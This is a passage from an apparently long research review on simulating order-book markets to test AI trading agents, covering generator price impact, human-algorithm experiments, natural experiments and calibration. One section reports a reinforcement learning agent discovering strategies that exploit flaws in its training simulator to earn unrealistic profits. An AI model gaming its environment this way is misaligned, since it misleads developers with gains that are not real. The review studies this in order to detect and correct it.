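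The generator did less well with limit orders. A large waiting bid moved the price more than the market orders did, which the researchers had not expected. They traced this partly to the network's heavy reliance on the balance of bids and asks at the best prices.

Many studies of real markets find that the impact of a large order, split into pieces, follows a square-root law:

impact = *Yσ*(*Q*/*V*)<sup>0.5</sup>,

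where *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the day's trading volume, *σ* is daily volatility and *Y* is about 0.5. If volatility is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.1%, and an order four times as large moves it by 0.2%. Li, Liu and colleagues report that impact in MarS follows this law.

Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LOB-Impact Benchmark* that the MarS test did not separate the mechanical reaction from the rest of the reaction, so order-book mechanics may have produced some of the square-root shape. They tested five newer generators on five US shares. Each generator received 100 small market orders, spaced so that they made up 10% of all market orders. In a "visible" run, the orders entered the network's input as usual. In a "blind" run, the exchange executed the orders, but the network's input included neither the orders nor their effect on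 the book.

The blind run contains only the mechanical reaction. Impact was at least three times as large in the visible run as in the blind run for all 25 combinations of generator and share, and more than ten times as large for 16 of them. The generators therefore respond to a tested trader, but too strongly and for too long.

For the chipmaker AMD, the best-fitting exponents were between 0.66 and 0.93 instead of 0.5, so quadrupling an order multiplied its impact by 2.5 to 3.6 instead of 2. *Y* was between 2.2 and 8.6, or four to seventeen times the usual value. After a large real order ends, the price typically reverses a third of the move within one or two times the order's duration, and half within ten times that duration. In four of the five generators, the price ended beyond the level it had reached when the orders stopped. It fell back in the fifth, but that generator's prices drifted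 so much without any added orders that the fall is weak evidence that the impact faded.

The square-root law is an average over many markets, and nobody can observe how these orders would have moved AMD's real price, but an error this large probably doesn't come from using the law as the benchmark. The generator with the most realistic data also won't necessarily respond most realistically to orders. For Microsoft shares, the generators that resembled real data more closely tended to be further from the law, while for Alphabet they tended to be closer to it.

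### Reaction or extrapolation

A generator learns which recorded orders followed a given market state. Even when that state is common in the recordings, different orders can follow if the AI agent creates it, and those are the orders a tester wants to predict.

After a run of, say, 20 purchases, the network tends to generate more purchases, because in the recordings such a run often came from one large buyer who had split up an order and went on buying. It does this even if the AI agent made all 20 purchases and has finished buying. The network has learned the large buyer's behaviour along with everyone else's, so it partly continues the agent's own order.

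Some of this response is still realistic. Real traders also see anonymous orders, and a market maker who saw 20 purchases might well raise its prices in case more followed. The extra purchases are the mistake, and they could help explain why generated prices stayed so high after the last order.

Nigmatulin and colleagues suggest that the generators' short context windows may be another cause. The windows held 500 or 4,000 recent messages, while the AMD test ran for about 40,000, so a network may no longer have had any record of the price before the buying began. A longer window might fix this, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a network from inventing a large buyer.

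When the agent does something rare or absent in the recordings, the generator has to extrapolate. Li, Liu and colleagues ran MarS on real cases of market manipulation in China. The distributions of simulated and real spreads overlapped by more than 87% in normal periods, but the overlap fell during the manipulation. They propose using such a fall to detect manipulation. It also suggests that a simulator used to test an AI agent may be least reliable when a trader behaves unusually.

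Unfamiliar shares may cause a similar problem. Four of the five shares in the LOB-Impact test were in the generators' training data, and *Y* for these ranged from 1.7 to 19. For the games company EA, which was not in the training data, it was between 12 and 50. One share is little evidence. However, the generators still produced orders for EA as usual, and a user can't tell from an individual order whether the training data contained thousands of similar cases or none.

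### Agents that profit from the generator's mistakes

A learning agent makes these errors more serious, because it searches for whatever earns money in the simulator. Coletta, Jerome and colleagues first looked for weaknesses by hand and found three strategies that made unrealistic profits:

- **A naive market maker** kept its bid and ask a fixed distance from the best prices and took no account of its inventory.
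- **An imbalance strategy** kept a bid for 200 shares near the best price and an offer of only 20. The network took the large bid as a sign of rising prices and produced orders that pushed the price up. The agent bought on the way up and still made a profit when it sold everything at the end.
- **A pricing strategy** placed a small sell order below the best ask. Because the network sets its own sell prices relative to the best ask, they followed the agent's order down. Meanwhile, the agent sold larger quantities and later bought them back more cheaply.

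A simple reinforcement learning agent, then trained as a market maker, discovered a combination of the first two strategies by itself. Its profits would probably disappear in a real market.

The researchers built three new versions of the generator to remove the first two weaknesses:

| Generator | Imbalance strategy | Naive market maker | Realism of generated prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Profitable | Profitable | Good |
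| More inputs | Roughly breaks even | Loses money | Slightly better |
| No imbalance at the best prices | No longer controls the price | Loses slightly | Poor: moves of over 20% from the day's opening price |
| Imbalance over a random number of price levels | Loses heavily | Loses heavily | Mixed: moves of around 10% |

Making the generator harder to exploit generally made its prices less realistic, though adding inputs improved both realism and resistance to exploitation. The pricing weakness remained in all three versions. The comparison covers only strategies the researchers already knew, so a new learning agent might find others.

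This casts doubt on profits that an agent earns in the simulator that trained it. Li, Liu and colleagues trained an agent in MarS to buy a large quantity within five minutes. It began about 0.06% worse than the best version of a standard strategy that spreads purchases evenly over time, and ended 0.02% to 0.06% better. They measured the improvement inside MarS, so it could reflect better trading, errors in the generator or both. Coletta, Jerome and colleagues recommend testing a strategy in several generators, perhaps judging it by its worst result. A firm with records of its own trading could also check whether a generator reproduces the profits that the firm's existing strategies earned.

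### Combining a generator with separate traders

In *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation*, Shi and Cartlidge (2023) placed a neural order generator, trained on five days of Intel orders, inside ABIDES alongside rule-based traders. The generator uses recent events to predict when the next one will come and whether it will add or cancel a bid or an ask. It gets the type of event right 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The recent events include the other traders' orders. If another trader acts before the generator's next planned order, the generator discards the planned order and draws a new one.

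With 15 momentum traders in the market, the standard deviation of the price was 14.0 when the generator's response to them was switched off and 24.6 when it was on. With 15 traders who bet against recent trends, it was 10.9 without the response and 8.1 with it. Without the response, the simulation therefore understated both how much momentum traders raised volatility and how much traders betting against trends reduced it.

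They also added a trader that bought between 1% and 50% of market volume for ten minutes. At 1%, the generator did not respond. At higher levels, the impact caused by its response grew more than proportionally with the buyer's share of volume, whereas the square-root law implies that impact grows less than proportionally with size. A hand-written safety rule makes new limit orders larger when the quantity waiting at a price falls below a set minimum, so the response to an agent that empties the book is not entirely learned.

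*Controllable Financial Market Generation with Diffusion Guided Meta Agent* (2024) describes another hybrid, in which a neural network steers an agent-based model that generates the orders. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* describes a hybrid with a simpler generator, in which the chance of each type of order depends on the quantities waiting in the book. The generator didn't properly capture the impact of market orders beyond the quantities they used up, so the modellers added a mechanism for it by hand. Impact now rises more and more slowly during a large order and partly reverses afterwards. This makes an agent's trading costs more believable, but it isn't independent evidence of how other traders react, because the modellers specified the reaction themselves.

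Trained generators usually reproduce ordinary order flow better than hand-written populations of traders do, but they explain less. In an agent-based model, every order comes from a simulated trader, so the modeller can see whether market makers or value traders bought after the AI agent's sale, then remove one group and run the day again. A generator produces orders without simulating traders, their inventory limits or their need to cut losses. It could therefore reproduce the chain of market makers dumping their holdings in Gao and colleagues' Flash Crash model only if it had learned that pattern from similar episodes.

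A generator also has no separate traders who could notice that the agent sells every afternoon and change their strategies. Retraining it on newer data would capture such a change only after the agent had traded in the real market. Adding traders that keep learning could fill this gap, but Shi and Cartlidge's traders follow fixed rules. Any hybrid may also count some traders twice. The recorded orders already include those of real trend followers, so adding 15 simulated ones increases the influence of trend following by an amount that nobody can measure from anonymous data.

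## How people and firms have reacted to trading algorithms

People have traded against software in laboratory markets since 2001, and on exchanges for longer. A modeller can check simulated reactions against how people reacted in these markets. In a laboratory, the researcher controls who trades and what they know, but the groups are small and little money is at stake. Exchange records cover large markets and real money, but rarely show which orders came from a program.

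### People trading against software

Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM (2001) were the first to let people and programs trade with each other in a continuous double auction, where anyone can bid, ask or accept an offer at any moment. Their experiment, reported in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, used extended versions of two trading algorithms. One, by Gjerstad and Dickhaut, works much like the heuristic belief learning traders in ABIDES.

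The second algorithm, ZIP, applies a profit margin to the worst price the trader can accept. In an example from *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review for the UK government, a seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks $2.20, and a buyer with the same limit and margin bids $1.80. The algorithm then adjusts the margin in response to market activity. Dave Cliff developed ZIP in 1997 after showing that constrained zero-intelligence traders can miss the equilibrium price if the supply and demand curves differ enough in steepness. The near-perfect efficiency Gode and Sunder found therefore depended partly on the curves they chose.

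Das and colleagues found that the programs consistently earned significantly more from trade than the people. This surprised them because markets with only people or only programs had come close to perfect efficiency in earlier experiments. Prices in those markets had also converged on the equilibrium, but in the mixed markets people and programs kept trading far from it.

A modeller could therefore have matched the human-only and program-only markets well and still been wrong about the mixed one. Saxena and colleagues' market of six different language models was similarly hard to predict from markets that each used only one language model.

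The proportion of traders using a program also matters. The UK review describes Kaplan's Sniper, a program that won a trading tournament at the Santa Fe Institute. It waits while others bid and ask, and accepts an offer only when the price is attractive or time is running out. If every trader uses it, nobody trades until just before the close. An experiment with a few such programs among many people would show that they do well, but not what happens once most traders have switched to them.

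In the high-frequency trading experiments in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, Cartlidge and Cliff found that faster programs could make the market less efficient and end up trading mainly with one another instead of with people. Programs can end up doing this without anyone changing strategy, because a fast program takes most good offers before a person can respond. ABIDES can simulate this effect of speed by giving each trader its own delay. However, a fixed rule would not capture strategic reactions, such as a person giving up on a market where good offers keep disappearing.

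### People who only expect an algorithm

In all these experiments, the programs' orders changed the market directly. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, removed that effect by changing only what people believed about the other traders.

In the experiment described in their 2015 working paper, six people trade an asset for 15 one-minute rounds. Each round, the asset pays a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 units of experimental money with equal probability, averaging 24. Its fundamental value is therefore 360 at the start and falls by 24 after every round. By round 10, six dividends remain, so the value is 144. Everyone has a printed table of these values, but prices in such markets usually rise far above them and then crash.

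The researchers divided 216 people equally among three conditions, with 12 markets in each:

| Condition | What participants knew | Who was in the market |
|---|---|---|
| A | All the traders were human | Six people |
| B | A program might be trading | Six people |
| C | A program might be trading | People and a program |

The result depends only on conditions A and B. The experiment included condition C so that people in B could truthfully be told that a program might be present. To give participants similar ideas about what such a program would do, the main experiment showed everyone a picture of the most common words that people in a preliminary experiment had used to describe how they expected an algorithm to trade. People in C knew that another person would receive the program's earnings, so they had no reason to treat it less generously than a human.

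Farjam and Kirchkamp found clearly smaller bubbles when people thought a trading program might be in their market. Traders in the same market influence one another, so each condition has 12 independent observations (one per market), not 72.

This reaction was purely strategic, since no program used up waiting orders or moved the price in either condition. A paired run in ABIDES with a newcomer that sends no orders would show no effect, because the background traders have no beliefs about who else is in the market. A modeller could test for this reaction in a market of language models by changing one sentence of the prompt.

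One possible explanation is that people expect programs to be more rational, which makes it riskier to buy an overpriced asset in the hope that someone else will pay more. In an experiment by Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan (2014), reminding participants that the others had answered the same questions about how the market worked also produced smaller bubbles. Another is that trading against programs is less exciting. People playing computer games are less aroused when they know their opponent is a program, and excited traders produce larger bubbles.

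Other evidence on expectations is mixed. Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) found that prices stayed closer to fundamental value when people knew that software was trading. However, they explained what software traders were only to the group that had them, so the explanation may have affected prices. Leal and Hanaki (2018) and Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) found that announcing that robots might be present made no difference to the quality of prices. The effect may depend on what people expect the program to do.

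Bubbles can disappear when people know exactly what the programs do. Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2013) placed one person in a market with five programs that bought and sold at fundamental value, and told the person so. No bubbles formed, unlike in their markets of six people. But the researchers changed both the other traders' behaviour and the person's knowledge of it, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

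### People who run the programs themselves

In these experiments, the researchers chose the programs, but in a real firm people also decide when to start, stop or replace an algorithm. In *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), participants could choose from several robots, start or stop them at any time, and continue to trade by hand. The control sessions allowed only manual trading.

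The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* reports that bubbles were as large and as frequent as in the control sessions. In the early periods, bid-ask spreads were significantly wider, and prices sometimes crashed or surged within moments, which did not happen under manual trading.

The asset market was the same general type as Farjam and Kirchkamp's, but robots didn't shrink the bubbles. One difference is that participants knew other people controlled the robots, so they had less reason to expect rational trading. The early crashes suggest that people need time to learn how their programs interact. A simulation that starts recording only after its learning traders' behavior has stabilized would leave out this learning period.

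Few simulations include a human supervisor who can switch off a trading program. Gao and colleagues' simulation of the Flash Crash, for example, has market makers with inventory limits but no such supervisor. A supervisor could end a crash sooner by halting a program that keeps selling, or deepen it by withdrawing one that is still buying.

### Speculative attacks by people and by Q-learners

Researchers can also compare people and algorithms by giving both the same task separately, such as a speculative attack. In a speculative attack, traders bet against something such as a currency's fixed exchange rate, and they succeed only if enough of them attack. Suppose there are two traders, and an attacker loses 1 if it acts alone and gains 2 if both attack, while staying out earns 0. Each trader does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Both attacking and both staying out are therefore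 Nash equilibria, which makes the crisis self-fulfilling.

In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) had Q-learners play a larger version of this game in 1,000 simulated sessions for each setting, and compared their behaviour with theory and with published experiments on people. In some versions, each trader first receives a noisy signal of the payoff from a successful attack and attacks if the signal is above some threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer attacks.

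| Situation | Theory | People | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private signals | Crisis or no crisis | A crisis in 12% of cases | Can settle on a crisis |
| Private signals become more accurate | Threshold rises | Threshold falls | Threshold rises |
| Signals are public instead of private | Crisis or no crisis | Lower threshold | Higher but less predictable threshold |

The 12% figure comes from Kim and Palfrey (2023), whose participants knew what an attack would pay. Yang contrasts it with a theoretical prediction of 50%, but that prediction assumes the two equilibria are equally likely, which the theory does not establish. The Q-learners could settle on attacking even without information about the payoff.

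The difference is clearest when private signals are poor. People then become very cautious, while the Q-learners attack more often. Yang suggests that the learners overestimate how likely the others are to attack and that people underestimate it. The learners are still more cautious than they should be in theory, and each could earn more by attacking at a lower signal. With accurate signals, the learners may instead attack so readily that they lose money on average.

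People and Q-learners respond to information in opposite ways, which matters more to a modeller than the exact thresholds. A model whose simulated traders behave like people will predict that more accurate private information encourages attacks, when it would discourage them if the real traders are Q-learners. The model would also be wrong about public information, which makes people attack more readily and Q-learners less readily. The Q-learners could even learn to coordinate on news unrelated to the payoff.

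But Yang did not put people and algorithms in the same market, so the study shows how their behaviour differs, not how people would respond to the algorithms. The same is true of the comparison of language models with human subjects in the bubble experiment. Yang's human results also come from several separate experiments. Among the algorithms, Yang found that learners attacked more often if they had a lower learning rate or kept exploring for longer. This is consistent with Dou and colleagues' finding that the settings strongly affect what Q-learners do.

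### Natural experiments on exchanges

Comparing shares with a lot of algorithmic trading to shares with little is misleading. If the first group has narrower spreads, the algorithms may have narrowed them, or traders may have chosen to use algorithms in shares that were already cheap to trade. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something outside the traders' control changes the amount or speed of algorithmic trading.

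*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) uses a change in how the New York Stock Exchange published quotes to study the effect of algorithmic trading on liquidity. Until 2003, staff published changes to the best bid and ask by hand. The exchange then began publishing them automatically, which gave algorithms fresher information. It introduced the change in stages, so for a time only some shares had automatic quotes.

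The logic is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the average spread falls from 8 cents to 6 in the shares that switch, and from 8 cents to 7 in those still waiting. The effect of the change is

(6 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −1 cent.

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected all shares, such as a calmer market. If the change also added 20 electronic messages a minute, and its other effects were negligible, each extra message narrowed the spread by 0.05 cents.

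Farjam and Kirchkamp note that Hendershott and colleagues found that liquidity increased with algorithmic trading. For shares in large companies, spreads narrowed and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. However, the quantity available at the best prices fell, so the improvement mattered most for small orders. The study's main weakness is its assumption that automatic quotes affected spreads only through their effect on algorithmic trading. People watching prices on screens elsewhere also received fresher prices and may have traded differently because of them.

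Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2021), in *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, studied 42 stock markets between 2001 and 2011. They used the dates on which exchanges began to offer co-location, which lets trading firms place their computers next to the exchange's own. On average, algorithmic trading improved liquidity and made prices reflect information better, but it increased short-term volatility. Farjam and Kirchkamp cite simulations by Gsell (2008) in which algorithmic traders also made prices reflect information better but reduced volatility.

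A third natural experiment uses heavy rain, which disrupts the microwave links some firms use to send prices between Chicago and New York faster than by cable. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) compared trading with and without these disruptions. When the fastest traders lost their advantage, market makers lost less to better-informed traders, and trading became cheaper.

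A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a fraction *q* of a market maker's trades are with fast traders who know that the price is about to move by 5 pence. The market maker quotes a distance *h* either side of the current price. It earns *h* on each ordinary trade and loses 5 − *h* on each trade with a fast trader, so it breaks even when

(1 − *q*)*h* = *q*(5 − *h*), or *h* = 5*q*.

If *q* is 20%, the market maker has to quote 1 penny from the price. If rain reduces *q* to 10%, half a penny is enough. To reproduce this reaction, a simulation needs market makers that adjust their quotes to such losses, because one that always quotes the same distance from the price would make more money in the rain.

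Market makers lost less to informed traders both when automatic quotes increased algorithmic trading in New York and when rain slowed the fastest traders. These results are compatible because automatic quotes helped many algorithms, including those that keep their own bids and asks up to date, whereas rain removed an advantage that only a few firms had.

In the simulations, too, Wah and colleagues' market makers usually increased the total gains from trade, while the latency arbitrageur reduced them. The natural experiments support the direction of these results but not their size, because the modellers invented the simulated traders' strategies and trading opportunities.

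These studies also measure mechanical, rule-based and strategic reactions together. Firms probably have little time to rewrite a trading program during an hour-long disruption, so most of their reaction should come from existing rules. Changes that last for months give firms time to develop new strategies. Shkilko and Sokolov found similar effects when the speed advantage disappeared for good, so the cheaper trading did not depend on the change being brief.

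### How far firms let AI agents act

Most of the algorithms in these older studies followed fixed instructions, and there is still little autonomous trading by newer AI agents to study. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey:

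| What the firm's agents may do | Share of full-survey respondents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with human approval for certain steps | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The rows overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent. They cover every use in finance, and the most common agents help with office work and coding. For any one sensitive task, such as executing trades or making payments, no more than 9% of respondents (about nine firms) expected to use agents, even counting plans for the next year.

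The regulators describe the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not about the whole industry. Firms also reported their own use, and some may not count an older trading program with a learned policy as an "agent". The survey is therefore better evidence that few of these firms give agents broad autonomy than it is of how much trading AI does.

Other reports from November 2026 also suggest that financial firms limit AI's autonomy. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions to be limited. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a survey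 in which nearly half of capital markets firms have generative AI in production.

Traders don't expect AI agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the survey figures are consistent with it.

Human approval could keep AI agents from adding to a short crash. If a person takes ten minutes to approve a sale, the agent can't respond to a five-minute crash before it ends. Approval may not prevent herding over a day, though, if people at many firms accept similar recommendations. Most simulated language-model traders send orders without human approval, which few of the surveyed firms yet allow.

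Firms may also share suppliers. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that respondents considered most important, and 81% of firms relied mainly on suppliers' own safety assurances, according to 凤凰网. A firm that relies on these assurances may know little about the system it runs, which would make it harder to tell whether its agents resemble a rival's. The figures cover all kinds of AI system, so they don't show that trading agents share models.

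### Finding an agent's orders in the data

Even if AI agents traded widely, researchers would struggle to measure how other traders responded, because public order data are anonymous and a buyer doesn't learn whether the seller was a person or a program. In the working paper, Farjam and Kirchkamp cite an estimate by De Luca and Cliff (2011) that algorithms took part in up to 70% of trading on major European and US exchanges. But such an estimate can include any kind of algorithm, from a program that splits up a pension fund's order to a high-frequency market maker.

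Researchers often infer the type of trader from its behaviour, for example by treating rapid cancellations as a sign of an algorithm. Mistakes in this classification hide real differences. Suppose half of all orders come from AI agents, and the classifier mislabels a fraction *e* of each group. Then

measured difference = (1 − 2*e*) × true difference.

If market makers widen the spread by 1 penny more after an agent's order than after a person's, and the classifier mislabels 20% of orders, the measured difference will be only 0.6 pence, and at 50% it will be zero. The problem is worse if the classifier makes more mistakes when markets are volatile, because its errors may then look like a reaction to the agents.

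Regulators can do better because they can obtain records that identify who placed each order, which is how the study of the 2010 Flash Crash could separate high-frequency traders from others. But these records don't show which model chose the trade. Ren and colleagues point out that an audit trail still shows what a language-model agent ordered, but no longer shows why. The supplier can update the model while the account stays the same, and an error in the agent's memory can carry over from one day's trades to the next.

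A supervisor who wanted to study reactions to AI agents would therefore need to link each order to the model version, instructions and inputs behind it, and to any human approval. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. With such records, a gradual introduction of agents across shares or firms could serve as a natural experiment, as the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automatic quotes did.

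Public trading contests offer a smaller source of data. Ren and colleagues describe live arenas in which language-model agents trade real or paper money, so observers know which agent made each decision. Paper trades never reach an exchange, so other traders cannot react to them. Real-money trades can provoke a reaction, but a small account may move the price too little for anyone to detect.

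## Whether a model can be fitted to market data

Market records rarely show how traders respond to a particular AI agent, so modellers usually check a simulation against measurable data, mainly prices and orders. The easier check is whether the simulation reproduces stylised facts. Calibration is stricter because the modeller has to find the parameters that bring the simulation closest to one market's data. Someone testing an AI agent needs correct parameters as well as a close fit, because the parameters determine how many trend followers the agent will meet and how strongly each will react.

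### Tests on stylised facts

Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, compiled a catalogue of stylised facts and ways to measure them. Many use the return over a period Δ*t*, which is ln *m*<sub>t+Δt</sub> − ln *m*<sub>t</sub> for a mid price *m*. Many also use autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. These are the main ones:

| Stylised fact | Measure | Usual finding in real markets |
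|---|---|---|
| Heavy tails | Kurtosis or tail exponent of returns | Extreme returns far more common than under a bell curve |
| Unpredictable direction | Autocorrelation of returns | Close to zero beyond about 20 minutes |
| Volatility clustering | Autocorrelation of squared returns | Positive for several days |
| Long memory | Autocorrelation of absolute returns after a gap *τ* | Falls as *τ*<sup>−β</sup>, with *β* between 0.2 and 0.4 |
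| Limit order prices | Distribution of distances from the best price | Power law with an exponent of about 1.6 |
| Order lifetimes | Time until a trade or cancellation | Power law with an exponent of 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Daily rhythm | Trading volume by time of day | High at the open and close, low in between |

With long memory, the autocorrelation of absolute returns decays slowly. If *β* is 0.3 and the autocorrelation is 0.20 after one day, it is still 0.10 after ten days and 0.05 after a hundred.

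To estimate the tail exponent, researchers often take the largest 5% of absolute returns and calculate

tail exponent = *k* / Σ ln(*x*<sub>i</sub>/*x*<sub>0</sub>),

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the threshold for the top 5% and *k* is the number of returns *x*<sub>i</sub> above it. If the threshold is 2% and the returns above it are 2.2%, 2.6% and 4%, the exponent is about 2.9. A real estimate needs far more than three returns.

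Vyetrenko and colleagues tested two ABIDES markets. One had 100 zero-intelligence traders. The other had 50, plus 25 heuristic belief learners, 24 momentum traders and a market maker. Both produced heavy-tailed returns, and the mixed market was closer to real US shares. But in both, successive one-minute returns were correlated in a way that real ones were not. The mixed market also had the least trading at the open and close, when real markets have the most, and too many of its orders arrived almost simultaneously.

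The order-book measures expose failures like these, which a test on returns alone would miss. Many modellers test only returns and often judge the result by eye. Pino, García and colleagues (2021) point out in *Similarity Metrics for Transfer Learning in Financial Markets* that stylised facts are not themselves a metric, since researchers compare the shapes of graphs.

Passing such a test is weak evidence for a model's rules because very different models pass, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' comparison. *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (Platt, 2019) notes that so many models with such varied behavioural rules reproduce similar facts that the facts can't be used to rank them. Modellers also often adjust parameters by hand until a model reproduces the facts.

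### Simulated moments

The method of simulated moments replaces the comparison of graphs with a single number. "Moments" here means any summary statistics of the data. The method works as follows:

1. The modeller chooses some statistics and calculates them from the real data.
2. The modeller picks a set of parameters *θ*, runs the simulation several times and averages the same statistics.
3. A formula measures the distance between the simulated and real values.
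4. A search program changes the parameters and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the distance stops falling.

The distance, or objective function, is

*J*(*θ*) = [*m*(*θ*) − *m*<sub>data</sub>]ᵀ *W* [*m*(*θ*) − *m*<sub>data</sub>],

where *m*(*θ*) is the list of simulated statistics, *m*<sub>data</sub> is the list of real ones and *W* is a table of weights. Modellers usually derive *W* from the uncertainty in the real statistics, so that imprecise ones count for less. If the statistics are uncorrelated, *J* is the sum of

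[(simulated value − real value)/standard error]².

Suppose the simulated volatility is 1.02% and the real volatility is 1.00%, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. The difference adds 4 to *J*. If the simulated tail exponent is 3.6 and the real one is 3.0, with a standard error of 0.3, that difference also adds 4.

The method assumes that the chosen statistics contain enough information to determine the parameters. Platt considers this assumption the method's most serious weakness, because the choice of statistics is arbitrary and can leave out important behaviour. The search can also get stuck at a set of parameters that is better than similar sets but not the best overall.

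Franke and Westerhoff (2011; journal version 2012), in *Structural Stochastic Volatility in Asset Pricing Dynamics*, used the method of simulated moments to compare seven models. All seven contain value traders and trend followers, and each group's demand has its own random component, so volatility changes as traders move between the groups. The models differ in why traders move: a built-in preference for one strategy, past profits, herding, or a growing fear of a correction when the price is far from fundamental value. They also differ in which of two formulas they use to turn these motives into movements.

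The researchers used 6,866 daily returns on the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2007 and matched nine statistics: the average absolute return, the tail exponent, one autocorrelation of returns and six autocorrelations of absolute returns. To estimate the weights for these statistics, they built 5,000 artificial histories by joining randomly chosen blocks of 250 or 750 days, which preserves most of the long memory within each block.

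The winning model combined herding, the built-in preference and the fear of a correction. The runner-up used the same three motives with the other formula. In more than 25% of the winning model's simulated histories, all nine statistics fell within the confidence intervals of the real ones. This is a better fit than it sounds, because a model that passed each of nine independent tests 86% of the time would pass all nine only 26% of the time.

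The winning model leaves out past profits, which make traders switch strategies in Brock and Hommes's model. An AI agent that made trend following unprofitable would therefore not directly cause traders in the winning model to stop using that strategy. The contest shows that a model can match these nine statistics without that motive, but it doesn't establish that real traders ignore profits.

### Bayesian methods

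Simulated moments produce one best set of parameters. Bayesian methods instead estimate how plausible every possible set is, given the data:

*p*(*θ* | data) ∝ *p*(data | *θ*) × *p*(*θ*).

The prior, *p*(*θ*), describes what the modeller believes about the parameters *θ* before seeing the data. The likelihood, *p*(data | *θ*), is the probability that the model would produce the data with those parameters. Combining the two gives the posterior, a distribution over parameters given the data. For most agent-based models nobody can write down the likelihood, so researchers estimate the posterior from simulations.

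In the simplest version, the modeller draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulation and keeps those whose output resembles the real data. Most draws fail, so this wastes many simulations. Neural posterior estimation uses all of them:

1. The modeller draws thousands of parameter sets from the prior and simulates a price history from each.
2. A neural network learns to work backwards, from a price history to a distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to the true parameters.
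3. The modeller feeds in the real price history and reads off the posterior.

A sequential version repeats these steps, drawing later parameters from the region that the first round found plausible.

Platt compared Bayesian estimation with several methods that minimise a distance and found the Bayesian estimates consistently better. He then tried the most promising methods on a large model of the UK housing market and concluded that calibration techniques need further development before they can definitively calibrate models of that size. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, tested neural posterior estimation and a related method that learns probability ratios. Both methods gave state-of-the-art estimates in their benchmarks and can handle several data series at once.

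Recent work mostly tries to reduce the number of simulations needed for calibration. *EvoMarket* (2026), a paper on a market simulator, cites benchmarks in which the computation needed for calibration varies by orders of magnitude and rises sharply with the number of parameters and the length of the data. *Calibrating Agent-Based Financial Markets Simulators with Pretrainable Automatic Posterior Transformation-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a network, trained in advance, that guides the search for parameter values. On two market simulators, this method was more accurate and efficient than earlier search methods, especially when calibrating to many market conditions.

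Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, train a second network to imitate summaries of the simulator's output. They ran 1,000 real simulations and used this network to produce the other 9,000 training examples. In two versions of the Brock–Hommes model, average run times fell from 65 and 68 minutes to 10 and 16. The average error also fell, although in one version the median error did not. They fitted the model only to data it had generated, not to market data.

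If the data contain too little information about a parameter, even a faster or better algorithm can't estimate it precisely without more data or a more informative prior. The likelihood of the Brock–Hommes model has an exact formula, so Zhang and colleagues could compare their estimates with a nearly exact posterior. In one version of the model, that posterior was narrow for the traders' forecasting biases but broad for how strongly they extrapolate the price's distance from fundamental value. The data were more informative about extrapolation in the other version, where traders respond more strongly to profits.

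Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, give figures for a version of Franke and Westerhoff's model in which traders do respond to past profits. They generated about 100 histories with known parameters and estimated three parameters from each. These are the results for a network trained from scratch:

| Parameter | How often the 90% interval contained the true value | Average width of the interval, as a share of the prior range |
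|---|---|---|
| Weight on past profits in choosing a strategy | 86% | 89% |
| How long traders remember profits | 92% | 68% |
| Noise in trend followers' demand | 90% | 25% |

Without using the data, an interval covering the middle 90% of the prior range would be 90% wide. The price history therefore provided almost no information about how strongly profits make traders switch, which a tester would need to know if an AI agent started taking money from one group. Each history had only 98 returns, so a longer one might help. The network may also have missed information in the data. There is no exact posterior to check it against, and the intervals would contain the true value about 90% of the time either way.

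### Two order-book models that researchers could not pin down

A model's parameters are not identifiable when several sets of values fit the data about equally well. Platt and Gebbie found this problem in two models with a realistic order book.

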